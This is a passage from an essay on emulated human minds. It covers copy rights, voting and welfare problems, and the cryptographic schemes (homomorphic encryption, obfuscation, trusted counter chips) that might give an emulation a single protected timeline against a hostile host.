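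The police may find the theft easier to prove after the fork. Sandberg notes that copies would be obvious witnesses against each other because they know so much about one another. But if Clara testified about the painting, she would also be confessing to the theft. Courts that protect people from incriminating themselves would presumably protect her, at least for anything that happened before the fork.

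Bea has no right to delete Clara, even if Ana signed a paper on Sunday saying that the woman in Lima would stop existing after a year. Clara can change her mind, just as Ana could have. Bea also can't permit anyone to copy Clara. She can permit a copy of herself, but this affects Clara too, since the new copy will know everything that Ana knew. The same problem arises with snapshots from before the fork. It seems fair that nobody should run one unless both women agree, and that neither may destroy the last one if the other is relying on it as a backup.

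If the two women earn their living from a skill that Ana learned, either could ruin the other by licensing cheap copies. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a related problem and suggest that the law might have to restrict what a single copy may sell, so that training remains worthwhile. Couples who own a business together often have similar restrictions, but Bea and Clara's would apply to something each carries in her own head, which seems much more intrusive.

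### The case against unlimited copying

Ana had one vote before the fork. Suppose her town elects a mayor by 5,100 votes to 4,900. If each copy can vote, somebody on the losing side could change the result by making 201 copies of himself. In LoadBear's fictional economy, renting a year of computing for one emulation costs about 7,000 dollars, so running 201 copies for election day would cost less than 4,000 dollars.

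Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either regulate the production or modify the rule of one person, one vote. Giving Bea and Clara half a vote each would remove the incentive to fork for extra votes. But Clara would still have only half a vote thirty years later, after living most of her adult life as a separate person from Bea, though she has to obey the same laws as her neighbours. A better rule might start each woman at half a vote and raise it to a full vote over eighteen years, about as long as a new child has to wait. People could still fork years ahead to gain votes, just as parents could have children for that purpose.

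The hardest case is a copy made illegally. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. Yet they allow that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, because otherwise the law would reward whoever made them. This would protect elections but penalise copies who did nothing wrong. Banning the mass-producer from office, or rerunning the election, would be fairer where that is enough.

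*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* supports the attempt but criticises some of Bostrom and Shulman's points as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, like an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world it doesn't fit. This criticism has some merit for voting rights. It is unclear whether Bea and Clara have two separate political opinions an hour after the fork, although they clearly do after thirty years.

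Copying could also make wages fall. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Whole brain emulation* summarises Hanson's picture of an economy in which an emulated worker applies for many jobs and makes a new copy for each one she gets. If one emulation is the best tax lawyer in the country, copies of her could fill every tax lawyer's job. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making another, so Hanson expects competition to push wages down towards the running cost. LoadBear puts the cost of renting the computers at about $1.60 per hour of work, which is too little to live on for someone who has to pay for food and housing.

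A welfare state would be in trouble sooner. Suppose a government pays every person 5,000 dollars a year, and running one person costs 2,000. Anybody could make 3,000 a year by starting a copy and keeping the rest of its income. If Ana and all her copies forked once a month, there would be more than eight billion of them in 33 months. Human populations grow too, but slowly enough for governments to adjust. For this reason, Bostrom and Shulman think a universal safety net would require limits on digital reproduction in the short run. In their earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), they considered mass-produced minds whose claims to resources and influence could become superhumanly strong.

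There is a case for letting people copy themselves freely. Nobody needs a licence to have a child, and people know far more about what their copies will be like than parents know about a baby. The copies may also be glad to exist, and a limit would prevent lives that were hard but worth living. But most parents love their children, and they can't have a thousand of them in a day. Bostrom and Shulman want regulation partly because firms and states that create minds may have no parental feelings.

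These arguments support limiting how many copies a person makes and requiring her to provide for them, but not banning a single fork like Ana's. A law could require her to share her property with the new person and deposit enough money to run that person for ten years, which would be 70,000 dollars at LoadBear's rent. This would rule out buying an election for 4,000 dollars and still allow a fork that somebody had planned and saved for. Unfortunately, only people with savings could then fork.

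### Why good hosts are not enough

A kind host might respect all these rights without any law. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, asks how far we can rely on such kindness. He starts from the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which a person is vulnerable to somebody if she needs something to flourish that only he can supply and that he is free to withhold. Ana needs computing time, only the host can supply it, and he can switch her off. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so Ana would be less vulnerable if several independent hosts could run her, or if rules restricted what each host could do.

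Chomanski tests his view with a story about a genie who offers a man called Balthasar the chance to let a frozen embryo grow up into a person with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also hide a device in the child's body that lets Balthasar alter her personality or kill her. Chomanski thinks it is permissible for Balthasar to accept if everyone always does what justice requires, but not if everyone is selfish and cruel. Institutions wouldn't help in the second case because the inspectors would be just as cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so Chomanski thinks the ethics of creating emulations depends mostly on the institutions that constrain hosts. He favours competing institutions over a single central authority.

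Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition would reject the first verdict. They hold that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. On their view, Balthasar would dominate the child even if he never touched the device. This gives Ana even more reason to want rules that bind her host.

Competition between hosts would help an emulated person only if she could leave her host. Moving means sending her file to a new host, and the old host can keep the original and go on running it. Another woman with the same memories would then still be under the old host's control. A secret copy can't look for a better host.

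Bostrom and Shulman would therefore let society inspect any computer capable of running a digital mind, including private ones, through something like child protection services. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector who reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards her memories of the visit, a rollback she would have agreed to. Inspections would make it riskier to hide copies on a large scale, though somebody would still have to find the computer.

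Well-intentioned efforts to make an emulation safe can also wrong her, as Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* with an emulation called Emma. A company builds Emma from thousands of people's brain scans and tries to make her safe and useful before selling her services. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this process would probably wrong her. Several could equally happen to Ana, including the destruction of copies, exploitation, confinement and the denial of any political say. Others, such as brainwashing and constant surveillance, come mainly from the company's efforts to control what Emma wants.

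The obvious remedies are incomplete. The company could back up each Emma before deleting her, but it would need to decide how often to do this, and somebody would have to guarantee that nobody destroyed the backups later. It could pay her, but wages are of little use if she can't look for another job or access the money. It could give later Emmas very pleasant lives, but this would do nothing for the earlier ones, just as a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger.

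Bradley and Saad also doubt that Emma could give valid consent, because the company would need it before starting the process that turns her into someone who consents. Ana, by contrast, had her own values before anyone copied her, so she could give valid consent to a fork unless her host had already reset her until she agreed.

### What the law covers now

Existing law does more to protect a person whose brain is scanned than the emulated person who results from the scan. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and information from it. Guido Girardi, a politician who had campaigned for the change, later bought a headset that records electrical signals from the scalp. He sued its maker, the American company Emotiv, for keeping his recordings. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them and told the health and customs authorities to examine the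 device.

Nobody could rebuild Girardi's mind from those recordings, but a court that protects them would presumably also protect a full brain scan, which reveals far more. Deletion is a sensible remedy for a recording, but if a firm were already running an emulation of Girardi, deleting his data would kill the emulation.

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It covers technology that reads or alters a nervous system, such as brain scanners, but it is doubtful whether it covers a program that runs after the brain has gone. European data protection law has a similar gap, since it gives rights to living human beings and generally not to the dead. Sandberg told Live Science that scanning will most likely destroy the original brain. If so, the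 original person would have died, and no legal system yet recognises a program as a natural person.

Bradley and Saad think many rights in the Universal Declaration would suit any person-like being, whatever it is made of. Ana could rely on those rights only after a court accepted that she is such a being. Until then, most of the available law treats her as a file. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping, but if a thief copied Ana from her host's computer today, she could not sue him, though her host could.

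## What must a single-timeline guarantee promise?

Ana can't yet sue anyone who copies her, so her protection would have to come from the way she runs. "The right to a single timeline" is too vague for an engineer to implement, so the engineer needs a rule that a machine can check at every step. Ana also needs to know what that rule doesn't cover.

### At most one new input

Each step takes Ana from a state S to a new state by way of an input. The core promise of a single-timeline guarantee can then be written as a rule about inputs:

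Ana never continues from S on two different inputs unless she has authorised a second continuation from S.

State 2, for example, can receive either the dinner invitation or the bad news about her father. Once it has received the invitation, nobody can ever run it on the news, on any machine.

| What the host tries | Does the core promise prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| Pausing Ana at state 3 | No |
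| Deleting every record of her | No |
| Copying the file of state 2 | No, but he can't do anything new with the copy |
| Running state 2 on the invitation and also on the bad news | Yes |
| Rolling her back from state 4 to state 2 and giving her the bad news | Yes |
| Running the same invitation and dinner again | No |

The host can still load state 2 after the dinner, but then he can only leave her stopped or give her the same evening again, which takes her back to state 4.

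"Input" must include any random noise the host supplies. Otherwise he could repeat the invitation word for word with different noise and get a different evening.

The system also has to commit to an input before Ana runs on it. Parno and colleagues considered a design in which a protected program works out its answer first, and the answer stays encrypted until the host confirms the step. They rejected the design partly because the host could see how long the program took and how much data it produced, and drop any step where these suggested a result he didn't like. With Ana, he might learn most of what he wanted to know from a long silence after a question.

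A host who can reset Ana can get her signature on almost anything, so the core promise must already protect her when he asks her to authorise a fork. This closes the loophole, because he then gets only one attempt from each state and she remembers the earlier ones. She should still specify which state he may use, how many copies he may start and where they may run.

### What else she would need

A snapshot that nobody ever runs satisfies the core promise perfectly. To live under the guarantee, Ana would also need the following:

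1. Nobody else can read her state. A host who could read it could run it in a program of his own that leaves out the check on inputs.
2. Nobody else can alter her state. If the host could change one memory in state 2, he would have a new state that had never taken an input, and the core promise would let him start from there.
3. She can check that an input is the only one for her current state without taking the host's word for it. He is the person most likely to lie about it.
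4. She can authorise a fork, and the new copy has the same protection. Otherwise one careless permission would create an Ana whom anybody could reset.
5. She can recover from a crash. Suppose the system has committed state 2 to the invitation, and the power fails before the computer saves state 3. If the rule were that nobody may ever run state 2 again, she could never continue. That is why the core promise allows the same input twice.
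6. There is a limit on how much of her life an accident can erase. Suppose a fire destroys her latest state and the record of the past month's inputs, and only a snapshot from a month ago survives. The snapshot is committed to an input that nobody has any more, so nobody can run it. The guarantee has turned a month's amnesia into death. (A commenter under Christiano's essay spotted this problem and asked for a small, known limit on the loss.)
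7. She can move to another host. The old host also has her latest state and could give it an input before the new one does, so the move has to shut him out. She also needs a recent copy of her encrypted state somewhere else, in case he refuses to hand it over.

Computer scientists call a promise that something bad never happens a safety property, and a promise that something good eventually happens a liveness property. The core promise is a safety property, as are the bans on reading and altering Ana's state. If the host breaks one of these, there is a definite moment at which he did it. Promises to recover Ana after a crash and to keep her running, as she wishes, are liveness properties. Breaking these has no such moment, because a host who has stopped her for a year can still say that he will restart her later.

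Parno and colleagues make the same division for protected programs. They require that an attacker can't force a program through an invalid step, and that a crash doesn't leave it unable to continue. They set aside attacks that stop the program, because the attacker could always turn off the computer. Ana's host could do the same, and cryptography can't prevent it. At best she could have a contract that required him to give her a set amount of experience by a regular deadline, such as an hour every week, so that somebody outside would know when he had broken it.

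Safety and liveness conflict when something goes wrong. A system that rejects every doubtful input never gives Ana a second timeline, but it may never let her wake up. If it accepts doubtful inputs after a fire, a host who wants to roll her back will falsely report a fire. Any exception would therefore need a witness the host doesn't control.

### Why software cannot do it alone

The guarantee has to hold against a hostile host who has the computer in his own building. He can copy, change or delete anything on its disks, cut the power at any moment and run as many machines as he can afford. Every message to or from Ana passes through him. Parno and colleagues assume an attacker with much the same control over software, storage and power, but they assume he doesn't physically read the computer's memory. Ana can't safely rule that out, because her host may have years to work on the machine.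 She has to assume that her encryption is sound and, in some schemes, that he can't break into one small device.

Suppose everything needed to run Ana is ordinary data on this host's disk, including her encrypted state, the program that checks her inputs and any keys hidden in that program.

1. Before giving her anything new, the host copies all the data to a second machine.
2. On the first machine he delivers the invitation. The program has to accept it, because an honest host might have had the same invitation to deliver.
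3. On the second machine he delivers the bad news. The program has to accept that too, because an honest host might have had bad news to deliver instead.

Nothing on the second machine could reveal what happened on the first, because the host made the copy beforehand and nothing connects the two. A program that rejected the bad news on the second machine would also reject it from an honest host. Better programming can't solve this, since each machine's behaviour depends only on the data and the input. A log of past inputs would be part of the copied data, and a clock would show whatever time the host chose. *Secure homes for digital people* reaches the same conclusion for all classical computers, meaning those that don't rely on quantum effects.

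Ana could do better by asking her sister to keep a list of Ana's steps and sign a message for each one, stating the step's number and input. Ana would then accept an input only with a valid signature. The host can copy Ana, but he can't copy the sister or make her forget that she has already signed the invitation for this step. If he then asks her to sign the bad news for the same step, she refuses.

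The sister could be a company or a tamper-resistant chip, as long as the host can't duplicate it or return it to an earlier state. Christiano says the critical ingredient is "me trusting someone on the outside", though he thinks a quantum device might remove the need for trust. That device would still depend on a quantum state the host can't copy.

A commenter under his essay proposed using a blockchain, a public record that many computers extend and that takes a great deal of computing to forge. Ana would post a hash of her state, wait until others had added to the record, and stop if she found too many posts of her own. The host could show her an old version of the record and forge the rest, but he would have to do more of that computing for each additional branch. This might deter a host who needed three thousand conversations, but it would do much less to stop one who needed two.

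### The evening that happens twice

The sister's signature doesn't prevent an exact re-run. The host can record everything that reached Ana during the dinner, including the signed messages, and feed the recording to a copy of state 2. Every calculation comes out as before, so every check succeeds again. More signatures from the sister wouldn't help, because he can record those too. As long as Ana runs on a computer that the host can copy, he can repeat any part of her life for which he has saved the starting state and the inputs.

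To stop an attacker from re-running an emulated mind, engineers would have to run the whole mind inside hardware that the attacker couldn't copy or rewind, which is a much bigger job than protecting one chip. They might not want to prevent every re-run, because the mind also needs to be able to repeat an input when it recovers from a crash.

The gap matters to Ana only if a repeated experience counts again, as Bostrom argues. If repeats don't count, a host who threatened to repeat the worst hour of her life a million times unless her sister paid him would be threatening no further harm. The host learns nothing new from a re-run, so he has little reason to do one unless he is cruel or wants a ransom.

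The core promise at least confines him to evenings Ana has already lived through, but it doesn't stop him from giving her a terrible hour in her only timeline and then repeating it. To prevent that, she needs the power to block what he sends her, which Christiano's virtual home would provide.

### Is cryptography the right answer?

Ana could avoid most of this by owning the computer she runs on. Another commenter asked why a digital person wouldn't do that, since people with bodies mostly keep control of theirs. Someone replied that this is the first choice, but predicted that most digital people would still live packed together in something like cities, on other people's infrastructure, so that they could talk at a reasonable speed.

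The delay could be serious if they ran fast. A signal takes about ten milliseconds to travel through a thousand kilometres of optical fibre and back. To somebody running at a thousand times human speed, that would feel like a ten-second pause after every sentence, so Ana might prefer to rent a machine close to her friends. Even if she owned her machine, she would need someone physically present to replace broken parts, and a burglar could steal it.

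Unlike cryptography, the law can order a host to keep Ana running and punish him if he disobeys. It works less well against hosts nobody has found. A participant in another online discussion compared the problem to online gambling, which a state could end completely only by banning computers. Otherwise, it has to accept some illegal gambling and keep policing it. The comparison seems right, but an illegal casino mostly takes money from people who chose to gamble, while one undetected host could hold thousands of people who never chose to be there.

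The same participant suggested changing human nature so that nobody wanted to torture a captive mind, but recognised that this would be hard to arrange. Sadists wouldn't volunteer, and everyone else would fear becoming easy prey for whoever refused.

Most people will probably rely on ordinary trust. Christiano expects his protections to remain too expensive for most digital people and hopes those people will feel secure for other reasons. People already trust surgeons and pilots with their lives, partly because of licences, reputations and the threat of prison. A patient's family would notice if she died, but a host could reset Ana every night without anybody noticing.

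One sceptic in the discussion doubted that the guarantee would help even those who could afford it. If Ana refuses to run without a valid signature, the host can leave her switched off. The guarantee then protects her only from a host who would enslave her but hesitate to kill her, and there may be few such hosts. The reply was that a host who could gain nothing from running her without permission would have no reason to acquire her. He accepted that this would remove the incentive to offer cheap hosting and secretly put the customers to work. It is a good answer in the case of the firm that bought Ana's file, because the firm wanted her labour. It doesn't help against a kidnapper who has the only copy of her and wants a ransom, since he can still threaten to delete it.

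The essay's argument that software alone can't guarantee a single timeline is sound regardless of the essay's purpose, and it applies to any program whose owner wants it to have only one history. One comment under the essay calls the proposal a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, not serious business. That description is fair, since the people it would protect don't exist and the cryptography requires too much computation to run on a whole mind yet.

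Another commenter thought that work on the problem now was probably wasted, because a superintelligent AI that shared human aims would solve it faster and better. If it controlled the whole world, it could also stop people from tampering with one another. This is a good reason not to put the problem ahead of more urgent ones. But this solution requires an AI that exists, shares those aims and controls every computer, and Ana would have to trust it as completely as she now has to trust her host. The AI would also have to arrive before anyone stole a snapshot. Anyone who holds an unprotected copy of state 2 can keep running it however he likes, and a guarantee that Ana adopts later would not protect the woman he wakes.

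## How can a mind be kept private on someone else's computer?

A single-timeline guarantee fails if the host can read Ana's state. Ordinary encryption protects a file stored on a disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it, so the host could read Ana's thoughts whenever her emulation was running.

### A house and a person in one program

In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano proposes first writing a simple program for the virtual home. He would then combine the home and the person into one program and scramble it with indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides how a program works but leaves it working. Finally, he would hand out the scrambled program and, he hopes, destroy every unprotected copy of himself.

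Ana needs the home because hiding her thoughts wouldn't protect her from pain. A host who fed signals straight into her simulated nerves could make her feel that she was burning, even if he couldn't read her mind. With the home in place, he can only deliver messages. If he sends a picture of a fire, the home stores it and Ana decides whether to look.

Christiano also wants computers inside the home that can check signatures and hold encrypted conversations. If Ana's sister signs her messages, the home can discard anything the host has forged in her name, though the host can still withhold her real messages. The home could also use a secret number in Ana's encrypted state to generate any random noise her brain needs, so that the host could not choose or predict it.

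Christiano thinks a comfortable virtual home could use terabytes of memory and trillions of operations a second without adding much to the computation the brain already needs. Making the home secure is harder, because an attacker can try trillions of malicious inputs until one triggers a bug that sends out Ana's code. Christiano thinks today's software engineering could not prevent this unless the home was extremely simple. He still expects writing a secure home to be easier in the long run than making the cryptography fast enough.

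### How the controller works

Obfuscation applies to a circuit, a fixed calculation that takes an input of a fixed size, gives an answer and stops, but Ana is a program that keeps running. In an appendix, Christiano avoids this problem by obfuscating a single step of the program, which the host then runs repeatedly.

The obfuscated step is the controller. It contains a secret key, sk, and the procedure C that turns one state of Ana and her home into the next. Between steps Ana exists only as a sealed file, S′[t], which is her state S[t] after the controller has encrypted and signed it. Suppose the host has the sealed file of state 2 and wants to deliver the dinner invitation. He gives both to the controller, which does the following:

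1. It checks the signature on S′[2] and stops if the signature is invalid.
2. It decrypts S′[2] with sk to obtain S[2].
3. It computes C(S[2], invitation), which gives the next state, S[3], and an output, such as Ana's reply.
4. It encrypts and signs S[3] to make S′[3].
5. It gives the host S′[3] and the reply.

Encryption normally needs fresh random numbers, which a circuit can't generate by itself. The controller can calculate them from the secret key sk, the state and the input, so a rewound controller never uses the same numbers for two different inputs.

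If the host opens S′[2], he sees only encrypted data. If he changes one memory in it, or pastes in half of state 4, the signature no longer matches and the controller stops at step 1. He also can't move Ana into a program without the home, because only the controller can decrypt her.

He can still rewind her, run a thousand copies of her at once, or switch them all off. Christiano accepts that somebody in such a home "can't really trust the basic nature of their reality".

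### What obfuscation promises

Ideally, an attacker with an obfuscated program would learn nothing from it except its output for each input. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that this is impossible for some programs. For example, a program might print a secret when given any code that behaves as it does. An attacker who could only submit inputs and see outputs would have no such code to enter, but one who has the obfuscated program can enter that program's code, which behaves the same as the original. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) recounts that the 2001 paper also proposed indistinguishability obfuscation as a weaker goal.

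The weaker goal concerns two circuits, C₀ and C₁, that are the same size and give the same answer to every input. An obfuscator meets it if no attacker with realistic computing power can tell the scrambled C₀ from the scrambled C₁ noticeably better than by guessing. With unlimited time, the obfuscator could list every circuit of that size in alphabetical order and output the first one that gives the same answers as the original. The output would be the same for C₀ and C₁, so nobody could tell which it came from. That search would take far too long, so the difficulty is to get the same effect without it.

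The definition doesn't mention secrets, so it protects sk only indirectly. If some equivalent controller of the same size would keep the key hidden, the obfuscated controller hides it too, because otherwise an attacker could tell the two apart. Someone still has to prove that such a controller exists. Christiano leaves this analysis to the reader as an easy exercise, but warns that this kind of confidence is risky in cryptography.

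The proof is awkward because the controller's outputs keep coming back as inputs. Theorists are still working on obfuscation for long-running programs. *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives a construction that accepts inputs of any length. It protects only pairs of programs that a particular formal system can prove equivalent, so anyone who used it for Ana would also have to supply that proof of equivalence.

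### Dividing the work

In 2021 Christiano guessed that obfuscation would slow a program down by a factor of about ten billion. At that rate, a computer that could otherwise run Ana at normal speed would take 317 years to give her one second of experience. He therefore suggested obfuscating only a small controller and protecting the brain with methods that need less computation.

One of these is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data. A scheme that Marten van Dijk and colleagues published in 2010 shows the idea with small numbers. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), Ana takes a multiple of 101, adds a small even number as noise, and then adds the bit:

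Encryption of 1: 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714

Encryption of 0: 4 × 101 + 4 + 0 = 408

To decrypt, she divides by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1 and an even one means 0. The host doesn't know the key, but he can add the two encrypted numbers and get 1,122. This leaves a remainder of 11, which is odd, and 1 + 0 is indeed 1. He can also multiply them and get 291,312, which leaves 28, and 1 × 0 is 0. Any calculation on bits comes down to additions and multiplications, so in principle he could run a whole brain without seeing any of it. (Real schemes use far larger numbers, which he can't guess.)

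The noise grows with each multiplication. If the host multiplies his result by 714 again, the remainder should be 28 × 7 = 196, but that is more than 101, so it wraps round to 95. Ana would decrypt this as 1, but the right answer is 0. Practical schemes avoid such errors by bootstrapping, an operation that reduces the noise while the data stay encrypted.

Homomorphic encryption alone can't protect Ana. Her reply to her sister comes out encrypted, and the host can't be given the key to decrypt it, because he could then decrypt her mind too. The encryption also lets him run any program he likes on her encrypted state, including one that erases a memory or terrifies her. Verifiable computation prevents this by making him supply a short proof that he ran the right program on the right data. The controller can check the proof with far less work than repeating the calculation would take.

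Sora and Enrico, in *MachinaIO*, a proposal to build practical obfuscation, describe the same division of work. Their obfuscated program only checks a proof and, if it is valid, decrypts a result. For Ana, the three tools would do the following:

| Tool | Job | What the host could do without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homomorphic encryption | Runs Ana and her home on encrypted data | Read her mind while it runs |
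| Verifiable computation | Proves that the host ran the right program | Change her mind by running a different program on it |
| Obfuscation | Hides the key in a controller that checks the proof, signs the new state and decrypts only what Ana sends out | Take the key and decrypt everything |

Christiano points out that the proof system would also have to resist an attacker who can rewind the controller. If the controller asked the host random questions, for example, the host could hear them, rewind the controller, and prepare answers. A single-message proof avoids this problem.

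Christiano's other guesses in 2021 were more hopeful. He thought homomorphic encryption might end up 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary computing, and that the overhead for proofs might be closer to 2 times than 100 times. Almost all the work would be brain simulation, and Ana doesn't mind if the host knows that, as long as he can't see the state of the brain. Methods built for this one purpose might therefore be much faster than general ones. He wouldn't have been surprised if the whole arrangement only doubled the cost, but he also found a factor of 10 or 10,000 quite plausible.

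### What people have measured

Homomorphic encryption is the most developed method. Kun works at Google on HEIR, which converts ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. In *Updates on HEIR homomorphic encryption* (2026), he timed a small neural network that detects credit card fraud. The network took half a millisecond on unencrypted data and two seconds on encrypted data, 4,000 times as long. IEEE Spectrum, as quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, puts the slowdown on today's processors at thousands to tens of thousands of times.

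Kun's figure is probably too low for Ana. His network is so small that it doesn't need bootstrapping, the slowest part of homomorphic encryption, which reduces the noise that builds up during computation. Each of Ana's states depends on the one before, so noise would keep building up and the host would have to bootstrap repeatedly.

Even so, we can use 4,000 for a rough estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap put the computing needed for a human brain, modelled as a network of spiking nerve cells, at about 10^18 operations per second. With encryption this becomes

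10^18 × 4,000 = 4 × 10^21 operations per second

Fugaku, the supercomputer that ran the mouse cortex, performs about 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. Ana would need two or three Fugakus without encryption and about nine thousand with it. If her host had only two or three, one day of her life would take eleven years to run encrypted. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, because the roadmap gives 10^22 operations per second for a model that includes each cell's electrical behaviour in more detail.

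Better hardware will reduce the overhead. Kun reports that colleagues ran an encrypted recommendation program on one graphics processor in about half a second, only 50 times slower than the ten milliseconds the unencrypted version took on an ordinary processor. The gap would probably be larger if both versions ran on a graphics processor.

Intel's Heracles chip, built for homomorphic encryption, performs the underlying mathematical operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. This does not eliminate the 4,000-fold overhead, because large programs do more than arithmetic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rosemary*, found that leading systems spend 71 to 85 per cent of their time moving data between storage and the processor, so even infinitely fast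 arithmetic would shorten those runs by less than a third. Their design does some of the calculation inside the storage device and runs on average 3.7 times faster than earlier accelerators.

The data are so bulky partly because a host needs special evaluation keys to calculate on somebody's encrypted data. These keys take up about 40 gibibytes per user in Kun's largest examples, and hundreds of gibibytes for encrypted language models. Such models also take seconds to produce each token (a word or part of one), even with several graphics processors, and the user has to decrypt and prepare the data again after every token. No published result comes close to Christiano's twofold overhead for anything as large as a brain.

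Proofs add further computation. In 2024 Louis Tremblay Thibault and Michael Walter needed about twenty minutes on a large server to prove that a single bootstrapping operation had run correctly. The operation normally takes well under a second, so proving it took more than a thousand times as long as running it. Even much faster methods would be far too slow to prove every step of an encrypted brain emulation.

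Obfuscation is still at a very early stage. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, the Machina iO team can take over six hours to obfuscate a circuit with four bits, and the result fills 50 gigabytes. If the circuit takes four bits of input, a table listing the output for each of the sixteen possible inputs could replace it. That table would also be perfectly obfuscated, because equivalent circuits have identical tables.

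The demonstration also left out parts of a full obfuscator. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) says that the software encrypted a built-in key instead of the whole circuit, that nobody could prove one of its components secure, and that its settings might be too optimistic. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) estimates that its method makes one step of obfuscation at least 2^118 times faster than before. Another step now takes almost all the time, and the paper still describes obfuscation as "far from practical".

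Ana's controller would have to accept a proof as part of its input. Sora and Enrico put suitable proofs at more than ten kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, while their software could handle only a few bits. The 2026 plan on PSE's *Machina iO* page still listed 64 bits as a goal. The theory behind the scheme also requires some of its settings to grow exponentially with the length of the input. The team plans to ignore this until it has a real product, because smaller settings don't necessarily make an attack possible.

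Nobody can yet check Christiano's factor of ten billion, because nobody has obfuscated a program big enough for a fair comparison. Homomorphic encryption became many orders of magnitude faster in its first decade, and in a comment under Schneier's 2020 blog post *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, the cryptographer Chris Peikert said obfuscation would probably improve in a similar way.

### What the security rests on

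Nobody can prove outright that these methods are secure, so cryptographers prove that anyone who broke one could also solve a mathematical problem that seems very hard. The more people have tried and failed to solve that problem, the more reason there is to trust the method.

Early obfuscation schemes relied on new problems, and attackers broke many of the schemes. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai announced *Indistinguishability obfuscation from well-founded assumptions*. Their construction relies instead on four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. One is that "learning with errors" is hard. This is the problem of finding a secret list of numbers from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. School algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but combining them makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. Many homomorphic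 encryption schemes depend on the same problem, including the one in *Towards a Functionally Complete and Parameterizable TFHE Processor* (2025). Nobody yet knows a quantum algorithm that solves learning with errors efficiently.

Another of the four assumptions concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. Peter Shor showed in 1994 how such a machine could find discrete logarithms, the problem that protected Ana's secret number in the Schnorr scheme. Ana could switch to signature schemes that should resist quantum attack, but Jain, Lin and Sahai's obfuscation has no such simple repair. Their 2022 version doesn't need learning with errors, but it still needs elliptic curves.

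*Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates for obfuscation meant to withstand quantum computers. Diamond iO also avoids elliptic curves, but relies on two newer assumptions, "evasive" and "all-product" learning with errors. In 2025 two groups published attacks on versions of the evasive assumption. Suegami says either of two changes would block the attacks. Ana would therefore have to choose between older assumptions that a quantum computer would break and newer ones that people have had little time to attack.

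Homomorphic encryption also carries a smaller risk. Kun explains that the evaluation keys the host holds are encryptions of the user's secret key. Cryptographers assume this is safe, but its safety doesn't follow from the hardness of learning with errors.

These risks are worse for a person than for a bank. A bank can replace its keys after a breach, and most of its old secrets lose their value. Ana can re-encrypt her current state, but not the copies that thieves have already saved. Anyone who breaks the encryption on those copies in fifty years can open state 2 and run it.

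Ana also has to trust whoever obfuscates the controller during set-up. That person knows sk and presumably sees her unprotected state, and she can't be sure that he deletes both afterwards. Several organisations might share the job so that the key stays secret as long as one of them is honest.

### Cheaper ways to keep her private

An enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the operating system can't read. Data stay encrypted in main memory, and the processor decrypts them only inside the enclave. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded, so Ana's sister could check that the home was in place before anyone sent Ana's state there. Because an enclave computes on decrypted data, it avoids the enormous overhead of homomorphic encryption.

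In exchange, Ana has to trust the processor's maker and hope that her host can't break into a chip he owns. Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves many times. Kun says he isn't an expert on hardware security, but he has little confidence in such hardware because of how his colleagues who break it for a living talk about it.

A host may also learn a lot without decrypting anything, by watching which parts of memory the program uses and when. *Obelix* (2025) describes a tool that hides these patterns, but its tests suggest that the overhead may be too high for large, complex programs. Ana might need less of this protection than most programs. If her emulation updates every nerve cell in the same order at every step, the pattern looks the same whatever she is thinking. But her emulation would probably have to run on many chips, and a weakness in their shared design would expose all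 of them.

Ana could instead keep homomorphic encryption and split the key among her sister, a lawyer and three charities, so that any three of the five could together decrypt her outgoing messages. Sora and Enrico want obfuscation because such committees have two weaknesses. At least three members would have to be online whenever Ana wanted to communicate with the outside world, and any three who met in secret could decrypt everything without anyone else noticing.

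She could also put the key in a small tamper-resistant chip that checks the proofs and decrypts her messages, while the encrypted brain runs on ordinary machines. Engineers could build such a chip long before anyone can obfuscate a controller, though a host who broke it open would have the key. The host could duplicate an obfuscated controller but not the chip.

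## How can a trusted chip enforce one timeline?

Besides keeping a key secret, a tamper-resistant chip can keep a count that only goes up. In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano uses such a count to enforce the single-timeline guarantee. The chip needs very little computing power, because it doesn't run any part of Ana.

The chip has its own secret key, separate from the controller's, and a count, k. When the host sends an input x, the chip signs the pair (x, k) and raises the count by one. Ana's sealed state contains her step number and the chip's public key. Before running a step, the controller checks that the chip signed the input together with Ana's current step number.

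### An attack at step 41

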